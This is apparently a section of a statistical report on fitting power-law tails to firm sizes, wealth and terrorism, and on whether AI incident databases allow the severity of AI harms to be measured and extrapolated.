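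Malevergne and colleagues applied the test to the populations of US cities in the 2000 census. It did not reject a power law for the roughly 1,000 largest cities, with ζ = 1.4 ± 0.1, but it rejected one when they included many smaller cities. Clauset and colleagues obtained a similar exponent, 1.37, from 580 cities in the same census. They could not tell from a likelihood ratio test which distribution fitted better (p = 0.93).

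The test has had more trouble with firms. *A New Method for Measuring Tail Exponents of Firm Size Distributions* (Fujimoto, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2011) applied it to the workforces of Japanese firms in 2004. The test put the lower end of the power law at the 17th largest firm, which had 84,899 employees, although the plot looks straight down to about 60 employees. This happened because the very largest firms were somewhat smaller than the power law predicts, which bends the plot, and the test placed the lower end of the tail at that bend. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore set aside the 16 largest firms, thinned out the rest and ran the test again. Setting aside the largest values is reasonable for describing an economy, but those values matter most for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

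Bee, Riccaboni and Schiavo (2017), in *Where Gibrat meets Zipf*, checked how often such tests find a power law in lognormal data. They first applied three tests, including the one Malevergne and colleagues had used, to the revenues of 2.25 million French firms. The tests found a power-law tail in only the largest 1,600 to 3,480 firms, with ζ between 1.11 and 1.18, though these firms earned 42% to 49% of all revenue. Bee and colleagues then drew samples from a lognormal fitted to the same data, and the three tests found an equally long "power-law tail" in 62%, 71% and 25% of them. The French data therefore give no good reason to prefer a power law to a lognormal, even for the largest firms.

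Results differ for other populations of firms. *A tale of two tails* (Montebruno, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) used the workforce sizes that employers reported in the population censuses of Victorian England and Wales. Its tests supported a power law over a lognormal for 1851 and 1861 but were inconclusive for 1881.

The exponent is less certain than the many reports of ζ = 1 suggest. Bottazzi and colleagues generated 10,000 samples of 500 values from a power law with a true exponent of 1. Regressions on binned data, like Axtell's, wrongly rejected that exponent in 60% to 70% of the samples, when a sound test would have done so in 5%. The Hill estimator met the 5% standard, but it failed badly when they altered the distribution so that ζ = 1 held only in the limit of very large sizes. In the most extreme version, its average estimate from the top 500 of 2,000 values was 1.475, and it rejected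 the true exponent every time. *On Zipf's law and the bias of Zipf regressions* reports that another common method, regression of rank on size, is biased towards an exponent of 1 for the leading class of tails that only roughly follow a power law. Part of the agreement on Zipf's law may therefore come from the method.

Exponents also vary with the measure of size. Fujimoto and colleagues estimated ζ for American firms at 0.85 by sales, 0.89 by employees and 1.21 by fixed assets. With these exponents, the chance that a firm in the tail is at least 1,000 times as large as the tail's lower bound would be about 1 in 340 by sales and 1 in 4,100 by fixed assets. In Japan, fixed assets had the smallest exponent of the three, at 0.80. The exponent by number of employees was 0.82 in Austria and 1.65 in Lithuania.

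Choosing the lower bound remains a problem in current work. *Employment-access constraints in the 15-minute city* (2026) fitted power laws to firm sizes within US metropolitan areas. With a lower bound of 30, the average α was 1.81 (ζ = 0.81), which implies an infinite mean. The main analysis used an estimate that concentrates on larger establishments, 2.46 (ζ = 1.46), which implies a finite mean.

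### Incomes and wealth

Recent work puts the tail exponent of wealth at about 1.3 to 1.4, below Gabaix's range of 1.5 to 3 for incomes. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) builds an economic model to reproduce exponents of 1.4 for wealth and 3.4 for consumption. With an exponent of 1.4, the chance that a value in the tail is at least 1,000 times the tail's lower bound is 1 in 16,000. With an exponent of 3.4, it is 1 in 16 billion. Tail exponents can therefore differ greatly between quantities, even for households in the same economy.

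Rich lists give similar values for wealth. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) applied the Hill estimator to the 400 largest fortunes listed by the Norwegian magazine *Kapital* from 2011 to 2025. The exponent averaged 1.30, with no visible trend. Each estimate used only the top fifth of the list, at most 80 fortunes, so its standard error is about 0.15. Many of the same people also appear year after year, so the estimates vary less than they would with 15 independent samples. The paper's theory predicted an exponent of 1.5 to 2.0, and the paper attributes the lower estimates to the list covering only the top 400 fortunes. But raising the lower bound of an exact power law does not change ζ, so if that explanation is right, Norwegian wealth does not follow an exact power law.

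Tails can also change over time. *UK Income Inequality and Taxation, 2000–2023* (2026) fitted a distribution with a power-law tail to British incomes. The tail coefficient for income before tax drifted down, meaning the tail became heavier, while the coefficient after tax stayed fairly stable apart from fluctuations around the financial crisis. Both coefficients describe the same people in the same years and differ only because of the tax system. According to the paper, the coefficient is most sensitive to the top incomes, which are also the least certain.

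A single exponent may not describe the tail even within one year's data. In *Generalized Pareto Curves*, Blanchet, Fournier and Piketty (2017) divided the average income or wealth of people above a threshold by the threshold itself. Under an exact power law this ratio is ζ/(ζ − 1) at every threshold, for example 3 if ζ = 1.5. In the data, the ratio varies even within the top 1%, and it typically falls at first and then rises towards the very top. A lognormal cannot produce that rise, because its ratio keeps falling towards 1. The richest people are therefore further above the rest of the rich than a lognormal would predict. By contrast, the largest American firms are smaller than Zipf's law predicts.

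Charpentier and Flachaire show in *Pareto models for top incomes and wealth* that fitting a simple power law to top incomes can give biased estimates of inequality "even with millions of observations". The generalised Pareto distribution was much less sensitive to the threshold, and a further extension of the power law was less sensitive still. They applied these models to South African incomes in 2012 and American wealth in 2013.

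All these estimates also depend on who is missing from the data. Surveys reach too few very rich people, and rich lists cover only the very rich. *Wealth Inequality and Planetary Boundaries in a Stylized Agent-Based Model* (2026) combined national surveys with the *Forbes* list of billionaires and found that both sources include few of the fortunes between about 10 million and 1 billion. An exponent fitted across that gap depends on how well the two sources match.

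Survey organisations sometimes cap the largest fortunes they report to protect people's privacy, a practice called top-coding. Capping the ten invented losses of the previous section at $10 million, for example, would make the losses of $20 million and $50 million both appear as $10 million. Treating the capped figures as exact raises the estimate of ζ from 0.64 to 0.75, which makes the tail look thinner. An analyst who knows that two of the losses exceeded the cap can include that fact in the likelihood, which gives an estimate of 0.60, closer to the original. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) makes this kind of correction for Australian household wealth. Each round of the survey has official caps, and a restricted version contains the uncapped figures, so the paper could check its correction against them.

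### Why these tails might arise

Since tests on the data are often inconclusive, economists have also looked for a process that would generate a power law. They usually start with the law of proportional growth of the engineer Robert Gibrat, who found in 1931 that a lognormal described the sizes of French industrial firms. Under Gibrat's law, a firm's percentage growth is random and does not depend on its size. Size is then a product of many random factors, so its logarithm is a sum of many random terms, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. Gibrat's law alone therefore produces a lognormal, which spreads out further every year.

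A minimum firm size turns the lognormal into a power law. Suppose that every year each firm doubles in size with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, except that a firm already at the minimum stays there rather than halving. In the long run, the number of firms growing from one size to the next each year must equal the number shrinking back. Since halving is twice as likely as doubling, there must be twice as many firms at each size as at the next size up, which is a power law with ζ = 1. If the probability of doubling is 1/4, there are three times as many firms at each size as at the next and ζ is 1.58, and if it is 1/5, ζ is 2.

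Malevergne and colleagues give the general formula. If a is the random factor by which size grows in a year, ζ is the positive solution of

E[a^ζ] = 1

where E stands for the average. Zipf's law follows whenever the average growth factor is exactly 1, as it is in the first example. The support for small firms can be arbitrarily weak, provided there is some, so the shape of the far tail can depend on a detail of how the smallest firms behave. An analyst looking only at large firms could not see that detail. The power law also takes time to form. In the example, a firm that starts at the minimum size cannot be more than 1,024 times as large after ten years.

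The entry and exit of firms can produce a power law without any floor. Suppose new firms keep appearing at the same size, grow by 5% a year and have a 5% chance of closing each year. Firms take about 14 years to double in size, and roughly half survive that long, so each doubling of size again leaves about half as many firms. The exponent is approximately the closure rate divided by the growth rate, which here is about 1. Malevergne and colleagues think a balance between births, deaths and random growth is a more realistic explanation of Zipf's law than an average growth factor of exactly 1.

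For wealth, the random factor is the return on investments. In *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, random returns alone produce a power law with ζ = 2.9, a tail much thinner than the real one. The model can match the target of ζ = 1.4 once the people in it also value wealth for its own sake.

These models show how a power law could arise, but they are weak evidence that one did arise this way. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), Axtell compared the standard random-growth model with the way firms actually grow and found that the real fluctuations were quite different from the model's. He described such models as closer to "fables" than to credible explanations. Even if one of them is right, the exponent depends on rates of growth and closure or on returns on investment, which can differ between countries and change over time.

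### The data behind these fits

Economists can argue in such detail because their data are unusually good. Firm size and wealth have natural units, so a firm with 10,000 employees is exactly ten times as large as one with 1,000. The data sets are also large enough to test one part of the tail at a time. Kondo and colleagues still had 8,100 firms after discarding those with fewer than 1,000 employees.

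The records also cover many years. In the five censuses between 1982 and 2012 that Kondo and colleagues used, the exponent for all firms stayed between 0.60 and 0.62 while the number of firms grew from 3.6 million to 5 million. This stability suggests that the shape of the distribution changed little over 30 years, but it does not support the power law, which fits the whole population badly.

The completeness of a dataset matters as much as its size. Before Axtell's study, researchers had often relied on Compustat, a database of firms listed on the stock market. One such study found that a lognormal distribution described the sizes of American firms very closely. Axtell's draft compares Compustat with the census for 1997. Compustat had 4,267 firms with 500 or more employees, about a quarter of the 16,079 in the census. It had fewer than one in a thousand of the nearly 3.4 million firms with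 fewer than five employees. The average Compustat firm had 4,605 employees, far more than the average firm in the census. Axtell could measure how many firms Compustat missed only because the Census Bureau had counted them.

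## Whether the severity of an AI incident is a measurable quantity

Unlike firms and fortunes, AI incidents have no common unit of size. The records include fatal car crashes, stolen money, offensive translations and false accusations of fraud, and most entries describe the harm in words rather than numbers. Before fitting a power law, researchers therefore need to test the premise that one incident can be 1,000 times as bad as another.

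### What the records contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of news articles and other reports, which contributors submit and human editors group into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so an entry need not involve actual harm. One early entry, for example, concerns self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. In the spring of 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives 1,600.

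The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined both sources with a third public repository, AIAAIC. After they removed OECD entries that involved no actual harm and merged duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Kondo and colleagues fitted a tail to fewer observations, 8,100 American firms with at least 1,000 employees, but they had a headcount for every firm. The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues records what kind of harm each incident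 caused, such as death, psychological harm or economic loss, but not how much.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AIID's incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates those harms in a separate step. The model doesn't see the original articles when it rates the harms, because their commentary had led it to misjudge some incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which has 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm: physical harm; financial loss; damage to property, infrastructure or the environment; malicious content; differential treatment of groups; and violations of privacy, civil rights or democratic norms. Each kind has separate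 ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all.

For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. The lowest level in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Many of the 1,166 incidents may therefore have cost nobody anything, even though the ratings look like a heavy tail, with many small losses and a few enormous ones.

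### Why a rating has no exponent

The tracker's ratings form an ordinal scale: a 4 is worse than a 3, but the numbers do not say how much worse. To get an exponent, an analyst has to supply that missing information. Suppose that the number of incidents at or above each level falls fivefold from one level to the next, and that the analyst assumes each level is b times as bad as the one below. Under a power law, making the severity b times larger divides the chance of exceeding it by b^ζ. Hence b^ζ = 5, and

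ζ = ln 5 / ln b

| Assumed ratio between levels, b | Tail exponent ζ | Density exponent α | Chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 × x_min | Mean severity of tail events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 1 in 9 million | 1.8 × x_min |
| 3 | 1.46 | 2.46 | 1 in 25,000 | 3.2 × x_min |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1 in 125 | infinite |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1 in 11 | infinite |

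Every row uses the same incidents and differs only in b, so collecting more incidents would not help. Using the ratings themselves as amounts would also assume ratios between the levels, and odd ones. Level 2 would be twice as bad as level 1, level 5 would be only 1.25 times as bad as level 4, and nothing could be worse than level 5.

Attaching amounts to the levels would solve this problem. MIT FutureTech, a research group, did so in a closely related scale for a survey of experts. The upper limits of the scale's first four financial levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. The top level starts at $100 billion, so no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Statisticians can fit a power law to losses grouped into such bands, much as Axtell did with firms that the Census Bureau had grouped by number of employees.

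But applying these bands to the tracker's ratings gives absurd results. The ten incidents at the top level would together have caused at least $1 trillion in direct losses. At most 332 incidents are rated above 1, so raising the loss threshold from $10,000 to $100 billion, a factor of ten million, would reduce the number of incidents by a factor of 33 at most. That implies a ζ of 0.22 or less, far below the values economists report for firms or fortunes. Either the tracker uses different bands or the language model rates some incidents much too high.

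The other columns of the scale are harder still to turn into amounts. For physical harm, level 3 starts at one death, level 4 at around 100 and level 5 above one million, so the ratio between levels rises from about 100 to about 10,000. The differential treatment column has no numbers, and its highest level is "systemic oppression at global scale". Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in different categories.

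Rating errors are another difficulty. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's rating might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. With bands 100 times apart, that would put the severity off by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This makes the ranking more credible, but even perfect agreement would not show how much worse one level is than the next.

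### Measuring inequality without amounts

Giudici and colleagues try to learn from the ordinal scale without inventing amounts for its ratings. They adapt two tools that economists use to measure income inequality. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on, and the Gini index summarises the curve as a number between 0 (everyone has the same) and 1 (one person has almost everything). Both tools normally require amounts that can be added up, so Giudici and colleagues instead count how many incidents have each rating.

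Giudici and colleagues first calculate a score that rises when more incidents have high ratings. It uses only the order of the rating levels, placed at evenly spaced ranks. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest score (0.359) and environmental harm the lowest (0.250). For their main analysis, they count incidents in a table for each kind of harm, with rows for the ratings 1 to 5 and columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then calculate a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once, and the corresponding Gini indices. The order is almost reversed on one of these indices, where environmental harm has the highest value (0.461) and malicious content the lowest (0.359). They suggest that the categories with high values may deserve closer examination when people set priorities.

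But these indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels. If all incidents had the same rating in all three columns, the formula would give 0.462, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has a rating above 1 for direct environmental damage. Environmental harm therefore ranks first because the database contains hardly any of it. The index would be just as high if all of these incidents had a rating of 5, since swapping the levels does not change the result. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity.

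If amounts follow a power law with ζ above 1, their Gini index is 1/(2ζ − 1), so an index of 0.5 corresponds to ζ = 1.5. This formula does not apply to the index of 0.461, which is based on counts of incidents per level, even though it would give a plausible ζ of 1.58. Ordinal measures can show whether ratings tend to be higher in one category than in another, but they cannot give the chance of an incident 100 times worse than any so far, because "100 times worse" has no meaning on an ordinal scale.

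### Deaths, money, people and claims

Some measures of harm do have a unit. Deaths are the clearest example, since ten deaths are ten times as many as one in any country and any year. But counting only deaths leaves out most of what the databases record. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hand-coded an early sample of about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the database's *CSETv0* shows that 8 of them involved loss of life. Even for those 8, the data field recorded only whether anyone had died, not how many people.

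Financial loss also has a natural unit, and some AI incidents come with a precise figure. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that used general-purpose AI to steal $25.6 million. Such figures are uncommon. CSET's annotators entered a total cost only if somebody had reported one, and they found actual or narrowly avoided financial harm in only 12 incidents of their sample. In the much larger MIT export, at most 22% of incidents have a rating above 1 for direct financial harm, and the ratings don't give an amount of money. Measuring severity in money also leaves out the harm when a chatbot threatens a student or an algorithm discriminates against somebody, unless the victim can prove a loss.

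The number of people affected covers more kinds of incident, and the OECD lists it with financial loss among the aspects of harm that may be quantifiable. But a count gives each person the same weight, however badly they were harmed. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), security researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses from an unprotected database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear spray, which put 24 workers in hospital, and another 30 needed treatment at the scene. By number of people, the Moltbook case is about 650 times as severe. The MIT export has columns for the number of people, but Paeth and colleagues point out that it is sometimes impossible to find out how many people an incident harmed.

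Insurance claims and legal settlements are better documented, because the parties had to agree on a sum. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the use of copyrighted texts to train its models, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history. That sum measures what both sides would accept to end the lawsuit, and Anthropic might have owed nothing for the same conduct under a different copyright law. The settlement also left the underlying legal question open.

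More than 700 lawsuits over generative AI began in the United States between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, but this figure counts suits rather than losses, and a pending suit has no loss amount yet. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely use AI barely appear in another study, which covered 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Insurers may also pay for AI-related losses without labelling them, since cyber policies generally cover a data breach whether or not the attacker used AI. Some harms have no claimant. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms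 to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. The researchers attribute the gap to the lack of any single victim who could hold the company to account.

One could convert all harms into a single unit, such as dollars. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If these two thresholds are treated as equivalent, one death or serious injury equals about $20 million in damage. Gomez and colleagues warn that putting different harms on one scale involves value judgments. Those judgments would affect the estimated tail, because assigning a higher dollar value to a death moves fatal accidents into the tail, while a lower value leaves mostly frauds and settlements there.

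### What counts as one incident

Even with a perfect unit, the exponent depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID lists the scandal once, but Paeth and colleagues note that each family's case could be a separate incident. Sexualised pictures that users of the image generator Grok make of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, can also be counted separately or together. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, and millions of them together a 4 or 5.

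The choice can change an estimate a great deal. The ten invented losses used earlier add up to $100.2 million and give ζ̂ = 0.64 with a lower bound of $1 million. Suppose the largest, of $50 million, was a fraud campaign that took $100,000 from each of 500 victims. An analyst who counts each victim separately gets 500 losses below the lower bound, and ζ̂ rises to 0.76. Suppose instead that the seven smallest losses all came from one flaw in a shared AI model. An analyst who counts them as one incident of $20.2 million gets ζ̂ = 0.33. The total harm is the same, but the estimated chance that a tail event exceeds $1 billion is about 1 in 200 with the first count and 1 in 10 with the second. The first count has nine tail events and the second only four, but the second still gives about nine times as many expected billion-dollar incidents.

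Both counts are valid. An insurer that covers one of the victims wants to know how large a single loss can be, while a regulator may care about the whole campaign. But an analyst has to use one definition throughout, and existing databases follow different rules. Allmendinger and colleagues count one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and keep records separate when unsure whether they belong together. The OECD's monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may appear as another incident.

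Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, of which three remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID had 12 matching entries, but these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries. One concerned an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Some entries do not describe an event. The OECD's *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of American consumers were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim.

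Gomez and colleagues argue that some harms have no natural boundaries. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If the chatbot contributes to these problems, the harm has no clear beginning or end. Prevalence surveys can measure something like this, but any division of it into incidents would be arbitrary, and so would a severity tail fitted to those incidents.

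### When the harm is due to AI

The definitions also differ in how directly AI must be involved in the harm. The OECD includes harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". CSET requires a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour, and not every incident in the AI Incident Database meets this standard. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in information and communication meet it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates the distinction with a child who accidentally calls an expensive number on a phone with an AI assistant, which is not the assistant's fault. By contrast, a recruitment tool is at fault if it recommends applicants based on their names and this leads to discrimination.

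Many serious cases lie between these two. The AI Incident Database lists a knife attack in Zurich that seriously injured three five-year-old boys, because the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Whether he would have attacked them anyway is a counterfactual question, and Paeth and colleagues consider such questions unanswerable in principle. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* also describes disputes over responsibility between model developers, data providers, integrators and users, with the losses falling under several kinds of insurance policy.

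Partial responsibility does not by itself change the exponent ζ. If AI accounted for half of every loss, all the attributable losses would be half as large and ζ would stay the same. But ζ can change if AI's share depends on the size of the loss. Very large disasters usually have many causes, so AI's share in them may be smaller. If the share fell in proportion to x^(−1/4), where x is the total loss, a tail with ζ = 1.5 for total losses would have ζ = 2 for the losses attributable to AI. An analyst would need to estimate the share separately for small and large incidents, and there are few very large incidents to estimate it from.

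### A narrow class with one unit

The best reply to these objections is that an analyst could study a narrow class of incidents with an obvious unit, instead of measuring every AI harm on one scale. Crashes of automated vehicles are a good candidate, because each crash is a distinct event and injuries and deaths are easy to count. American companies must report such crashes to the road safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues place crash filings in their most reliable category of evidence. Exposure can be measured in miles driven. Frauds using faked voices or videos are another candidate, with the money stolen as the unit. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for these frauds because nobody knows how many attempts fail. That is a problem for estimating frequency, but estimating the tail of severity requires only the amounts lost in the frauds that succeed.

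Severity can be measured for a suitable class of incidents. Henderson and colleagues set a precedent by fitting a power law to cyber events ranked by number of victims. CSET has also argued that data on tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones.

However, an exponent for one class of incidents may not hold for another. The number of deaths in a car crash has a low ceiling, because few people can be in or near the vehicles, so crash data would be of little use for estimating the severity of an AI failure in a power grid. The class with the best records also may not produce the worst incidents. Suppose that 99% of incidents belong to a class with ζ = 2 and 1% to a class with ζ = 1, with the same lower bound. Above about 100 times that bound, most incidents would come from the rare class, even though it would contribute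 only about ten of the first 1,000 records.

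## Whether there are enough large incidents to fit a tail

Even a large database of AI incidents may be too small to fit a tail, because only the incidents at or above x_min inform the exponent. This problem remains even if an analyst has chosen a narrow class of incidents with a natural unit, such as frauds that use faked voices or videos, and knows the amount stolen in each one. In the data sets of Clauset and colleagues, the tail contained 70 of 115 wars, but only 547 of 9,101 terrorist attacks and 521 of 203,785 wildfires. The AI Incident Database has about 1,600 incidents. About 96 of them would be in the tail if the share were the same as for terrorist attacks, and four if it were the same as for wildfires.

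### How many tail events are enough

As a rule of thumb, Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 observations for a usable estimate of the exponent. In their simulations, the average estimate of α over many samples of that size was within about 1% of the true value, so the bias was small. But an analyst has only one sample, and with 50 tail events the standard error is still about 14% of ζ.

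Finding x_min took about 1,000 tail observations in their test, though fewer may be enough if the distribution changes more abruptly at x_min than theirs did. With 100 observations or fewer, even exponential data usually passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law.

The likelihood ratio test is safer with small samples because it can be inconclusive. Analysts who looked only at the sign of R would often choose the wrong distribution. When Clauset and colleagues counted only results with a p-value below 0.05, the error rate fell to a few in a thousand, even for fairly small samples.

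### From the exponent to the risk

A small error in the exponent ζ can become a large error in the estimated chance of a catastrophe. The logarithm of the chance that a tail event exceeds size x is −ζ ln(x / x_min), so any error in ζ is multiplied by ln(x / x_min), which is 6.9 for an event 1,000 times as large as x_min. If ζ is estimated at 1.5, the chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 times x_min is 1 in 32,000. The table shows approximate 95% intervals around that estimate, assuming that the power law is correct and that the analyst knows x_min.

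| Tail events | Interval for ζ | Interval for the chance of exceeding 1,000 × x_min | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.43 | 5 in 100 million to 2 in 100 | 380,000 |
| 50 | 1.08 to 1.92 | 2 in a million to 6 in 10,000 | 310 |
| 100 | 1.21 to 1.79 | 4 in a million to 2 in 10,000 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 to 1.59 | 2 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000 | 3.6 |

The first row applies to AI at present. The MIT tracker gives only ten incidents its top rating for direct financial harm, and it lists no amounts for them. Even with ten reliable amounts from five years of records, the interval would run from one such catastrophe every 26 years to one every 10 million years.

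By the same calculation, estimating the chance to within a factor of ten in either direction takes about 78 tail events, and estimating it to within a factor of two takes about 860. Even establishing that the mean is finite takes at least 35 tail events when the estimate of ζ is 1.5, because with fewer the interval includes values below 1.

The largest incidents in the data are also much smaller than the worst ones the method is meant to estimate. Among 100 tail events with ζ = 1.5, the largest is typically about 20 times x_min. An analyst would need about 32,000 tail events to expect one larger than 1,000 times x_min. An estimate at that size from 100 events therefore relies on the formula holding up to about 50 times the largest event on record.

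### The error from not knowing the formula

The intervals in the table assume that the tail is a power law, which may be wrong. We can compare a power law with ζ = 1.5 and x_min = 1 to a lognormal truncated below the same x_min. Before truncation, the natural logarithm of the lognormal variable has a mean of −3.57 and a standard deviation of 1.79.

| Size | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 × x_min | 35 in 100 tail events | 37 in 100 |
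| At least 5 × x_min | 9 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| At least 10 × x_min | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| At least 1,000 × x_min | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Chance alone would typically change the first count by about five, so nobody could tell the two apart with 100 tail events. Yet their estimates for the largest size differ by a factor of about 300. The lognormal's estimate lies far below the interval that the previous table gives for 100 events, so an analyst who reported that interval as the full uncertainty would be badly overconfident.

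### Terrorist attacks

Researchers have fitted tails to several other kinds of rare disaster, and terrorism is among those with the most data. Clauset and colleagues analyzed the 9,101 attacks between 1968 and mid-2006, put the lower bound of the tail at 12 deaths, and estimated α at 2.4 (ζ = 1.4). The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.68). They could rule out an exponential, but not a lognormal (p = 0.78) or a stretched exponential (p = 0.44).

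Even with 547 attacks in the tail, Clauset and colleagues report a standard error of 0.2 for ζ, because they were unsure where the tail began. Their uncertainty about the number of tail attacks was 1,663, three times the number itself. If x_min were certain, the standard error would be only 0.06, and the 95% interval for the chance that a tail attack exceeds 1,000 times x_min would run from 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 7,000. With an error of 0.2, it runs from 1 in 240,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

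Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a similar database, with 13,274 deadly attacks, to ask how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. The attacks in New York killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next largest event in the data, a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007. They left the New York attacks out of the fit, resampled the remaining deadly attacks 10,000 times, and fitted a tail to each sample. They then calculated the chance that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more.

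| Fitted tail | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, x_min estimated each time | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The second row has the widest interval because the estimate of where the tail starts varied across the resampled datasets. In 15% of them, the procedure set x_min at 4 or 5 deaths, and these fits had a much heavier tail, with an average α of 2.21 (ζ = 1.21).

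The power-law and lognormal estimates differ by only a factor of three here, far less than in the invented comparison above. One reason is that an attack with 2,749 deaths is 275 times as large as x_min but only about five and a half times as large as the Sinjar bombing. Whichever formula the analyst chooses, extrapolating a short way beyond the largest observation is much safer than extrapolating a long way.

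The results also depended on how Clauset and Woodard grouped the attacks. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target came from different countries, made up 12% of the data but had a heavier tail (α = 1.93, ζ = 0.93). Fitting these attacks alone gave a 48% chance of an attack as large as the one in New York. That is higher than the 30% and 35% estimates for all attacks, although a part of the data cannot be more likely to contain such an attack than the whole. The estimates are compatible only because their intervals are wide. When they fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the estimate rose to 56%.

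They also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007, the chance was 19% under the lognormal and 46% under the power law. With 400 attacks a year it was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. The annual number of deadly attacks had ranged from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. Uncertainty about the frequency of attacks affected the forecast at least as much as uncertainty about the formula for their severity.

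The journal published the paper with several responses. Paddock (2013) reports in the journal's *Editorial* that the discussants questioned how best to model extremes and whether attacks are independent draws from a single distribution. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the intervals by simulating data sets of 1,000 attacks with a known chance of a catastrophe and counting how often a 90% interval contained it. They did this for three distributions, each with x_min either given or estimated. In four of the six set-ups, the intervals contained the true chance about 90% of the time, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

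One of the failures occurred when the data followed a power law only above ten deaths, which left fewer than a tenth of the simulated attacks in the tail. The other occurred when the data followed a generalised Pareto distribution, where the procedure tended to set x_min too low and estimate too heavy a tail. An analyst with real data does not know which of the six situations applies.

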